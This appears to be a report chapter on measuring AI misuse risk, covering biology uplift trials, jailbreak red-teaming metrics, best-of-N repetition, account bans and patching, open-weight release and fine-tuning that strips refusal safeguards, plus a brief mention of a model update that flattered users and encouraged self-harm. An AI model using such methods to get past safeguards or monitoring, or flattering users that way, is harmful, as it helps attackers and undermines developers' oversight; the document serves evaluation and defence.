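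One test shows how strongly measured uplift depends on the control group. On a long virology task, novices scored 53 per cent with AI and 58 per cent without it. The researchers had given all participants the published paper behind the task, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. The test also had other problems, including incomplete instructions and some refusals by the models. If the researchers are right about the paper, one well-chosen document gave novices about as much help as several leading models. An uplift figure for attackers who have to find everything themselves may then be much too high for attackers who already have the key paper.

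### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The gap between the two trials bears on a long-running dispute about *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. One side sees it as a strong barrier to biological weapons. It argues that written instructions leave out practical tricks, that some skills depend on trained hands and eyes, and that some know-how is divided among the members of a team. On this view, a novice could get a perfect procedure from a model and still be unable to carry it out. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, is a standard reference for this side.

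In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that this view lumps together easy and difficult skills. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. By their estimate, learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

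Jia and colleagues argue that many people can learn those skills, citing the roughly 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter an international engineering biology competition each year. Amateurs also work in community laboratories or at home. But most students have teachers, equipment and classmates, so these numbers are better evidence about attackers with some institutional support than about a person working alone.

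The Active Site trial is better evidence about people working alone, and its results partly support both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher. Hong and colleagues had expected this to be harder because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only about 6 per cent of all participants completed the three core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that watching someone do the work taught them things that written advice did not.

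SecureBio's reanalysis weakens the case that practical skill is a strong barrier, because much of what looked like a lack of skill turned out to be poor planning. But most people with a workable plan still failed, so some barrier remains. They might have succeeded with more time, or they might have needed judgement that takes years to acquire, and an eight-week trial cannot show which.

The two sides disagree most about which skills an attacker would need. If the easiest route to serious harm requires only routine work, a determined novice could probably acquire enough skill in several months, and sooner with good advice from a model. If every route to serious harm involves diagnosing unfamiliar failures, the attacker would need expert judgement, either from a model or from a recruit. Neither trial can settle this, because neither tested a complete route to a weapon.

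Even if the estimates of learning time are only roughly right, they imply that an indexed claim can safely treat novices' practical skill as fixed over two weeks. Over a year, novices may become competent whether or not they use AI, so the claim has to allow for that.

### Volunteers and motivated attackers

Volunteers can match attackers in expertise and still be a poor stand-in for them. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study protocol. It forbade them to study the tasks outside their sessions, which kept the comparison fair, but a determined attacker would surely study between sessions. Twenty-five of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. In the computer trial, most of the ten people who answered the written questions were hourly staff with no reward for good answers.

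An attacker might study every evening, pay for a course or ask an expert for help under a pretext. These steps could raise the attacker's chance of success both with and without AI, so they don't necessarily increase uplift. Someone who can easily consult an expert may gain less from a model than someone who cannot.

Unlike the volunteers, attackers also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and avoid suspicion. Hong and colleagues left out the first two steps, divided the work into separate tasks, and simplified some of them. The virus was also easier to make than many others, and Active Site notes that it is generally simpler to build than influenza.

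These differences push the estimate in opposite directions by unknown amounts. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. It is more useful for showing what people with little training, ordinary motivation and a ready-made laboratory could do. It does not measure how many people would attempt misuse.

### Skill in using AI

The participants in both trials were novices in biology, but their skill with AI varied, and most of them probably got less from the models than they could have.

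In the computer trial, models alone often scored higher than novices using AI. Models scored 49 per cent on a molecular biology test and 61 per cent on another biology test, while novices with AI scored 25 and 42 per cent. Many novices would have done better by copying the model's answer, but they would have needed to know which model to trust. About half of them expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices with AI did beat the models alone on an especially hard test of expert knowledge, but a few participants had found some of its questions online.

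The uplift formula uses the best strategy available to the class, but a trial measures the strategies that participants happened to choose. If a novice could copy the answer and do better than the average participant did, the trial underestimates what the class can achieve.

In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, even though several tasks depended on seeing whether something had gone right. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, less than the 2.5 million that AISI's smaller cap allows for a single attempt at a hacking task. The participants were chatting with models, not running agents, so their results are weak evidence about an attacker who runs an agent for days.

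The number of tokens used per session did not clearly predict who managed to grow cells, but the interval ran from moderately lower odds of success to more than double the odds. Token count is also a poor measure of skill, since people who get bad answers may use more tokens by asking again.

The six-attribute taxonomy of attackers separates technical sophistication from knowledge of the harmful field, and these trials support that choice. An evaluator who wants to cover novices with strong AI skills should recruit some, or train participants for longer than four hours. Testing the model without a human user is a further check, at least for computer tasks.

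Skill in using AI may also matter less as models improve. If the newest models give good answers even to badly written questions, poor prompting holds a novice back less. A "novice with little AI experience" would then be a more capable attacker each year, even if novices' own skills stayed the same.

### When the model supplies the expertise

A model that gives advice can increase the attacker's expertise, so the expertise in an indexed claim is not independent of what the claim is supposed to measure. This problem does not arise in the cryptographic game, because the scheme under attack cannot make the attacker's computer faster.

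Developers have to classify attackers by what they can do without the model being assessed. If skill with the model counted, a novice whom it helped enough would be classified as an expert, and the claim that novices cannot succeed would stay true however much the model helped. Developers must also decide whether to count skill with older models, because by late 2026 most people who lack a new model can still use older ones. The simplest solution is to measure attackers' skill without any AI and to specify separately which other tools they may use.

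Expertise also has to refer to the attacker's starting level, because people learn as they work. In the computer trial, scores on most tests rose during a session for people with AI and hardly changed for people without it. The people with AI may only have been getting better answers from the models. But someone who uses AI for months may also gain skills that they keep after they stop using it. A claim about what a novice can do in six months therefore has to account for what they could learn in that time.

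The unaided success rates of novices and experts give a rough idea of how much uplift is possible. In the earlier invented example, novices succeed 1 per cent of the time without a model and experts 60 per cent. A model that gave novices what the experts know and can do would raise the novices' rate by 59 percentage points and leave the experts' rate unchanged. A model that provided more than that could raise both rates further. Including unaided experts in a trial would therefore help to show how much of the gap between the two groups a model closes. The laboratory trial had no unaided experts, so we can't tell from it how many of the failures were due to inexperience and how many to the eight-week limit. Active Site suggests extending its method to other skill levels, such as PhD students.

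Evaluators can also divide expertise into parts and test which parts a model supplies. The models in these trials supplied a good deal of factual knowledge, but they were unreliable at planning DNA assembly and could not practise manual techniques for the user. A claim that specifies the attacker's practical laboratory skill would therefore depend less on the model than one that specifies the attacker's general expertise. A developer would still have to check which parts each new model supplies. In 2025, a claim could reasonably assume that the attacker needed to be able to plan the DNA assembly without the model's help. The 2026 models have corrected several of the mistakes that justified this assumption, so a developer who kept it would be counting as a barrier an ability that its model may now provide.

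## Time, effort and repeated attempts in red-teaming

A model can give people expertise only if it answers their questions. Red-teamers who test a company's safeguards call a method of getting around them a *jailbreak*. A *universal jailbreak* works across a range of harmful requests, so an attacker does not have to find a new one for each request.

The simplest result to report is whether anyone succeeded, but this no longer distinguishes one model from another. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. If every model fails eventually, it is more useful to report how much work each failure took.

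### Hours of expert work

AISI compared two unnamed models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first one's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get past the second's, about 40 times as long. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) added two comparisons from the same red team, which Davies leads.

| What the red team compared | Shorter time | Longer time |
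|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, both on biological requests | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model on different kinds of request | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological requests) |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Companies have put much of their effort into preventing biological misuse, so the same model can be hard to break for one purpose and easy to break for another. A claim that a model resists jailbreaks therefore has to specify the harm. More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. In a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, a model's score on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness.

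Figures from 2026 mostly concern hacking. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This may mean that strong protection has spread beyond biology, though a single figure for a different model is weak evidence of a trend. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI supplied. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours. These jailbreaks kept working through long tasks and apparently did not lower the model's scores on public hacking tests.

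A 40-fold increase is real progress, but seven hours is only one working day, and the radicalised researcher in Zhang's taxonomy has one to six months. The model's protection against that researcher therefore comes from the skill those seven hours of work require.

### Whose hours they are

The testers break safeguards professionally, and they sometimes get help that no criminal would. For its work with AISI on biological safeguards, OpenAI provided unreleased safeguard prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. It also let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off some defences and penalties so that the testers could examine parts of the system separately. If the seven-hour test involved similar help, an equally skilled outsider without it would probably need longer. AISI expects that a novice would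 need far longer to develop a similar attack.

But the time one team takes to find a jailbreak cannot show that everyone else needs at least as long. A success after seven hours puts an upper limit on the effort required of people with that skill and access, whereas a safety claim needs a lower limit. The time also depends on luck. Suppose the chance of finding a jailbreak is the same in every hour and the search takes seven hours on average. Then 13 per cent of searches succeed within the first hour, and if ten such teams work independently, the first success comes after 42 minutes on average. Davies calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric" and says that AISI is working on better ones.

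Human hours are also becoming a less complete measure of the effort an attack takes. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU hour, that search would cost more than $700,000. A group at RAND's OC3 level, with $1 million, could just afford it, but the individuals at OC1 and OC2 could not. Claims about safeguards therefore need to specify a computing budget as well as a number of expert hours.

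### Trying again

Attackers can sometimes succeed by repeating the same request, because models do not always respond to it in the same way. If each attempt is independent and has probability p of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula used for repeated agent runs. For example, if a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 (p = 0.001), an attacker has a 9.5 per cent chance of success with 100 attempts, 63 per cent with 1,000 and 95 per cent with 3,000.

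Testers who want to rule out success have to make many more attempts than the attacker. Suppose a developer claims that someone with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. For this to be true, the chance of success on each attempt must be below about one in 19,500. Testers would need about 58,000 failures in a row to support the claim with the usual 95 per cent confidence, because if the chance per attempt were any higher, that many attempts would have at least a 95 per cent chance of including a success. Even then, they would have tested only one request and one way of asking it.

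Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of repetition on Llama 2, a small and fairly old open-weight model. They gave it 50 harmful requests without a jailbreak. The model complied with none of them when they made each request once, but when they made each request 100 times, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer each for half of them.

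The attempts may not be independent. An attacker can learn from each refusal, which raises the chance of success next time, or the company can grow suspicious, which lowers it. Repetition is also an inefficient way to get help with a large project. If a project needs answers to 20 questions and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, the attacker needs 20,000 attempts on average. With a universal jailbreak, the attacker could get all 20 answers, so red-teamers concentrate on finding one.

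### When requests differ in difficulty

A published success rate is usually an average over many requests, and the average alone does not determine how much repeated attempts help. The table shows four invented sets of requests. In each, a single attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time on average.

| How the requests differ | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
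| All have a 1% chance | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Half have a 2% chance, half never succeed | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| Chances vary smoothly, most of them very small | 1% | 8% | 36% | 66% |
| One in 100 always succeeds, the rest never do | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, repetition helps an attacker most when all requests are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, the easy requests succeed early and later attempts go to the hard ones.

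Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a method of prediction. They assume that the chances for different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. (The third row of the table uses α = 0.3 and β = 29.7.) For a large number of attempts N on each request, the share of requests that succeed at least once is then roughly

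1 − C / N^α

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The smaller α is, the more requests have a chance close to zero and the more slowly the remaining failures disappear. With α = 1, doubling the attempts halves the failures. With α = 0.3, halving them takes ten times as many attempts.

The same formula can be turned round to give *Budget@τ*, the number of attempts per request needed to reach a target success rate τ. Feng and colleagues write it as N_τ:

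Budget@τ ≈ (C / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

For the invented requests in the third row, reaching 95 per cent would take about 640,000 attempts each. If every request had the same 1 per cent chance, 299 would be enough. In the second row the budget is infinite, since half the requests never succeed. (Feng and colleagues comment that a small α makes the budget modest, but their formula implies the opposite.)

They tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using several automated attacks on a small Llama model and on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. In three combinations of attack, model and judge, reaching a 95 per cent success rate actually took 223, 320 and 484 attempts. Predictions from 200 attempts per request came within about 20 per cent of these figures. An attacker with a simple program could make a few hundred attempts cheaply if nobody stopped them.

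Feng and colleagues also predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from the results of 100. Their average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method that assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate. The simpler method goes wrong because it assumes that a request that failed 100 times will never succeed. In one case it predicted a success rate of 77 per cent when the true rate was 93.

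The Beta distribution does not always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while a long tail of others rarely did, a pattern no single Beta curve can represent. Feng and colleagues offer an extension for requests that never succeed, but a few hundred attempts may not distinguish an impossible request from one with a one-in-a-million chance of success.

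The average success rate across requests also matters less to an attacker than the difficulty of the easiest or hardest request. An attacker who can use any one of several answers only has to get past the safeguards on the easiest request, while one who needs every answer must have enough time and effort for the hardest. A developer who reports only the average leaves out how much difficulty varies between requests, which readers need to know to assess either case.

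### Why published success rates are hard to compare

Researchers commonly report an *attack success rate*, the share of requests for which a method produced a harmful answer. The rate depends heavily on how many answers the method had to choose from. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier study that reported success rates of 89 per cent for its new method and 31 per cent for an established one. The new method had 392 answers per request, while the established one had only one. A method with a 1 per cent chance of success per answer would succeed 98 per cent of the time if it had 392 answers.

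Asking the same question many times can work about as well as an elaborate jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 each of 160 questions 50 times, under settings that made its answers vary widely, they recorded at least one success on 83 per cent of the questions. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in another study had scored 88 per cent with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but much of that method's apparent success may have come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also object that many of the 160 questions were not really harmful, so high success rates on them are weak evidence about safety.

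Giving two methods the same budget makes the comparison fairer, but which one wins can still depend on the size of that budget. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 methods the same number of calls to the model under attack. On a small Llama model, one method beat another by 60.5 to 43.5 per cent after 5 calls but lost to it by 91.5 to 96.0 per cent after 100. An attacker would therefore choose the first method if they expected to lose their account quickly and the second if they could keep going. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on another model. One method led another by 64 to 32 per cent under the original settings but trailed it by 16 to 66 per cent after they changed the budgets, though they also changed how the first method organised its search.

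He and colleagues count calls to the target model because an attacker is likely to run out of them. Companies limit the rate of requests, monitor for abuse and suspend accounts. Some methods also use a second model, which the attacker runs, and the method that needed the fewest calls to the target relied heavily on its second model. Among the methods that used a second model, none had both the fewest calls to the target and the least use of the second model.

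Success rates also depend on how success is judged. For the 50 requests that Nguyen and colleagues repeated 100 times, the rate was 100 per cent according to a check for common refusal phrases, 80 per cent according to a trained classifier and 50 per cent according to an AI judge with detailed instructions. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42 per cent. The phrase check had counted gibberish as success.

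A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, then after 100 attempts at each request it will report success on about 63 per cent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. A high success rate after many attempts may therefore reflect the judge's errors as much as the model's behaviour.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes such a curve from the defender's side, in which the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI ran this test without the classifiers and other safeguards that surround Astra in production, so the results probably understate the protection of the whole product.

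When a single number is necessary, cost per success, which Irregular recommends for agents, is more informative than the success rate. *TRACE* (2026) divides a model's cost per success with a defence by its cost per success without it. If an attack takes 2 attempts per success without the defence and 80 with it, the ratio is 40. This ratio is useful for choosing between defences, but a claim about an attacker with a stated budget depends on the 80 attempts, which many attackers could make.

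### Finding a jailbreak and reusing one

AISI's 40-fold comparison is between the time taken to reuse a known method and the time spent mainly on discovering a new one. The expert in the 10-minute test found and applied a method that was already public, while the testers in the 7-hour test had to develop their own. The result is good evidence that the newer model was harder to break for the first time, but the next person to use the new method would not need another seven hours.

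Reusing a jailbreak method often takes little effort, even when discovering it took great skill. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns research papers on jailbreaks into working code. Building the system required expertise, but adding each method then required very little. The system reproduced 30 published methods in an average of 28 minutes each, without human programming, including 8 that had no official code. On average, the success rates were within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones, though individual rates differed by up to 20 points.

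If 100 people share a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, and each spends 10 minutes applying it, the average time is about 14 minutes per person. Who does the difficult part matters more than the average, because one expert can do all of it and the other 99 users can be novices. For this reason, the smartcard evaluators' practice of scoring discovery and repetition separately would suit AI safeguards. Many people could spend seven hours preparing a jailbreak, whereas few could do the computation needed for the precomputed table against P-256.

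A claim that novices cannot get past a model's safeguards may become false when an expert publishes a jailbreak, even if neither the model nor the novices have changed. The developer should say whether its claim covers novices who use published jailbreaks, and whether it covers those who buy one or get one from a friend. If the claim excludes shared methods, it covers only novices working alone. To support a claim that includes them, the developer has to test the model against published methods and keep doing so after release.

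An expert with harmful plans has some reason not to publish a jailbreak, since the company could then fix it. Secrecy makes a fix less likely, but it also keeps the method from most novices. Researchers and hobbyists have different motives, such as getting credit, warning the public or improving the safeguards. AISI reports its discoveries to the companies and works with them on fixes.

### Monitoring, bans and patches

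Companies can reply that the repetition formula describes an attacker nobody is trying to stop. A company that hosts its own model can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, which limits the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and each failure carries a 1 per cent risk of a ban. An attacker with one account then has at most about a 9 per cent chance of succeeding before being banned, however many attempts they planned.

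With ten accounts, the chance rises to about 61 per cent, nearly as high as for 1,000 attempts with no risk of a ban. The protection from bans therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account. Identity checks might limit a lone novice to one or two accounts, while a criminal group could buy dozens. An indexed claim about a hosted model should state a limit on the number of accounts as well as on money and time.

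Monitoring can also make each further attempt less likely to succeed. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, the company trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This should work best against people who make many clumsy attempts, but it offers less protection against someone whose first jailbreak works, because the company may see no failed attempts. Automated searches that send thousands of requests are probably easier to spot than a patient expert, which would partly offset the human labour they save.

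Patches shorten the useful life of a jailbreak. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks that AISI reported before the launch of GPT-5.6, and it checks new models such as Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing. Suppose a company patches every universal jailbreak within a week, and an expert needs seven hours to find a replacement. To keep access for six months, the expert would need about 180 hours, or one working day a week. A group with a full-time expert could manage that, but a novice would lose access each week until somebody shared a new method.

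That calculation assumes each patch forces the attacker to start from scratch. According to Penligent, AISI expected further red-teaming of GPT-5.6 to uncover methods similar to those OpenAI had patched. If a small variation on a patched method works, finding it may take much less than seven hours.

Patching also helps more against harms that require continued access to a model. An attacker who relies on the model throughout a long hacking campaign is set back each time they lose access, but a patch or ban can't remove instructions that someone has already saved. Even against long campaigns, this protection depends on the company hosting the model, since it can't monitor or patch a copy on someone else's computer.

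## Access: hosted models and downloadable weights

People can use a model through a chat service, through an API that lets their own software send it requests, through a service that fine-tunes it for them, or by downloading its weights. Each option gives the user more freedom and the developer less control than the one before it.

| Access | What the user can do | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
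| Chat service | Ask questions and upload files | Nothing. It can limit requests, filter them, monitor and ban users, patch the model and withdraw it |
| API | Automate requests and build an agent around the model | Control over the surrounding software |
| Fine-tuning service | Retrain a hosted copy on their own examples | Confidence that refusal training still works |
| Downloaded weights | Run, alter and share copies | Request limits, filters, monitoring, bans, patches and recall |

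Cryptographers likewise define separate security games for attackers with different levels of access. Some attackers can only read encrypted messages, some can also have messages of their choice encrypted, and some can also have encrypted text decrypted. But none of these attackers starts with the key, whereas someone with a model's weights has the whole model.

An API differs from a chat window mainly in how many requests a user can send. Businesses have good reasons to send thousands of automated requests, so a developer has to set looser limits on an API.

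Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards even when the customer means no harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on harmless data of the kind a customer might supply. In 84 of 138 cases, the model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Simple detectors that read the model's internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A company that hosts the fine-tuned model could run such a detector alongside it, but someone with the weights could run the model without one.

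Zhang places the critical boundary at the point where anyone can download the weights, because the developer can no longer take the model back. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to an earlier version after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August and that people download more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, it could stop distributing the model but could not change or delete the copies people had already downloaded.

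A developer can also widen access gradually. Casper and colleagues discuss giving partial access before a full release, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

### How release changes a claim

Suppose a developer makes this claim about a hosted model:

> As of *1 December 2026*, no attacker in class *A* who uses model *M* through its API, with its safeguards on and from *at most ten accounts*, has more than an *ε* chance of achieving outcome *H*.

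If the developer publishes the weights, the claim has to become something like this:

> Until *1 December 2028*, no attacker in class *A* who has the weights of *M*, or a copy that anyone else has altered, and uses any tools available by then, has more than an *ε* chance of achieving *H*.

The claim about the published weights is much harder to support. It can't rely on filters, which the attacker can remove, or on a limited number of accounts. Only the cost of computing limits the number of attempts, and that cost can be very low. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An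 attacker with $1,000 could afford 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with the DeepSeek model, although the DeepSeek model made less progress in each attempt.

The claim also has to cover tools that nobody has built yet. A developer can account for falling prices by testing with a larger budget, but has no comparable way to account for better agent software or new fine-tuning methods.

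When a claim about a hosted model stops being true, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can do neither once the weights are published, but an expiry date on the claim is still useful because defenders then know how long they have to prepare.

Finally, the claim has to cover altered copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users will lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open model's safeguards. But one expert can remove them and share the result with novices, as with jailbreaks, except that the developer cannot send out a patch. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A claim about open weights should therefore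 describe both the person who alters the model and the person who uses it.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the published version refused harmful requests, which reveals little about what the model would do after an attacker retrained it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b before releasing it to find out how dangerous someone else could make it.

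They simulated an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still could not train a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they made one version that no longer refused requests and others that were as good as possible at biology or hacking. As an indexed claim, the conclusion reads roughly as follows:

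As of August 2025, gpt-oss-120b stays below OpenAI's High threshold for biological and cyber risk, even when a technically expert team retrains it. This applies to a team that has the weights, strong training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build such a model itself.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reached this conclusion after reviewing the tests. The claim is unusually specific about skill, money and access, but it doesn't specify how long the attacker may take, how large a chance of harm is tolerable, or how long the claim should hold.

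Refusal training gave almost no protection against this attacker. After retraining, the model refused close to none of the harmful requests and kept its general abilities.

In biology, Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the High threshold. On OpenAI's tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On external tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

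Retraining barely improved the model's hacking. No version outperformed o3, and none completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker working on their own computer could make that many attempts to find flaws in public source code, but one trying to stay hidden inside a live network probably could not.

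OpenAI did not retrain the rival open models, although an attacker could, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. Other gaps in the testing could make gpt-oss look safer than it was. The training data covered only some of the relevant skills, the agent software was simple, and OpenAI did not try to teach the model the hazardous material it had filtered out of the original training data. In many of the failed hacking attempts, the model managed its time poorly or gave up on a good approach too soon. Better agent software might correct some of these faults without any change to the weights, and people can keep improving that software for as long as copies of gpt-oss exist.

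The simulated attacker is an expert with millions of dollars, but OpenAI's High threshold for biology concerns help to novices. The two are consistent if an expert alters the model and a novice uses the altered copy. The study examined the expert's alteration of the model thoroughly. It is weaker evidence of what a novice could do with the altered model, because it relied on automated tests for this, most of them harmless stand-ins for the real tasks.

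### What it costs to undo built-in safeguards

Researchers have tried to design safeguards that survive retraining, so far with limited success. *TamperBench* (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences added after a model's initial training largely failed. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that such defences weaken as training continues. It assumes an attacker who chooses the data, the method and the number of training steps. Evidence that a defence holds for 1,000 steps applies only to attackers who stop by then, and an attacker with the weights has no reason to stop there.

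Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make doing so burdensome. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data has worked best. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), language models trained on filtered data resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. But in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that anyone with suitable data could reverse this kind of safeguard for less than $100.

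Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, trained protein language models of different sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. These models learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size.

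Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability. At the study's price of $4 an hour for a high-end chip, restoring a model with 150 million parameters cost about $1, one with 650 million about $14, and one with 3 billion between $47 and $79.

A model trained on filtered data never had the dangerous ability, so it automatically meets Google DeepMind's standard that restoring an ability should cost as much as creating it. But the protein result shows that such a model can still give almost no protection against an attacker with $100.

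The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. If it rose in proportion to size, restoring a model a thousand times larger than their largest would cost $47,000 to $79,000, though this is a very long extrapolation from small protein models. The lone researcher in Zhang's taxonomy, who has less than $1,000, could not afford that, but the criminal group with up to $1 million could, and might then share the restored model with the researcher.

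Their estimates leave out the cost of finding the data, though protein data is mostly public. The attacker also has to know how to retrain a model, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI systems can now help remove safeguards from biological models. The tests also measure how well a model predicts features of viral proteins, not how useful it is for causing harm.

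Light filtering of training data may not work even before an attacker intervenes. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model that has similar general ability and was trained without that reduction.

These findings matter for release decisions because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes. Among biological AI models other than language models, only 1.4 per cent have any safeguards, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*.

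### How far open models trail closed ones

The marginal risk of releasing a model depends on what attackers can already download. In July 2026, AISI matched each leading open model to a closed model with similar hacking ability and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated network attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI concluded that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

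The estimate is based on two open models and covers only hacking. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from these models, so the estimate may slightly understate their ability. AISI also warned that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

Later in July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, provided some early evidence by jointly testing Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with GLM-5.2 and the leading American models shortly before Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights. The American models' average score on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

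| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score for exploiting 41 known browser flaws | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited with the most severe result | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind on average, but it completed all of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. No model had done that before Mythos Preview in April, so the open model was only about three months behind by date of first success. It was further behind in reliability, since the best closed models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

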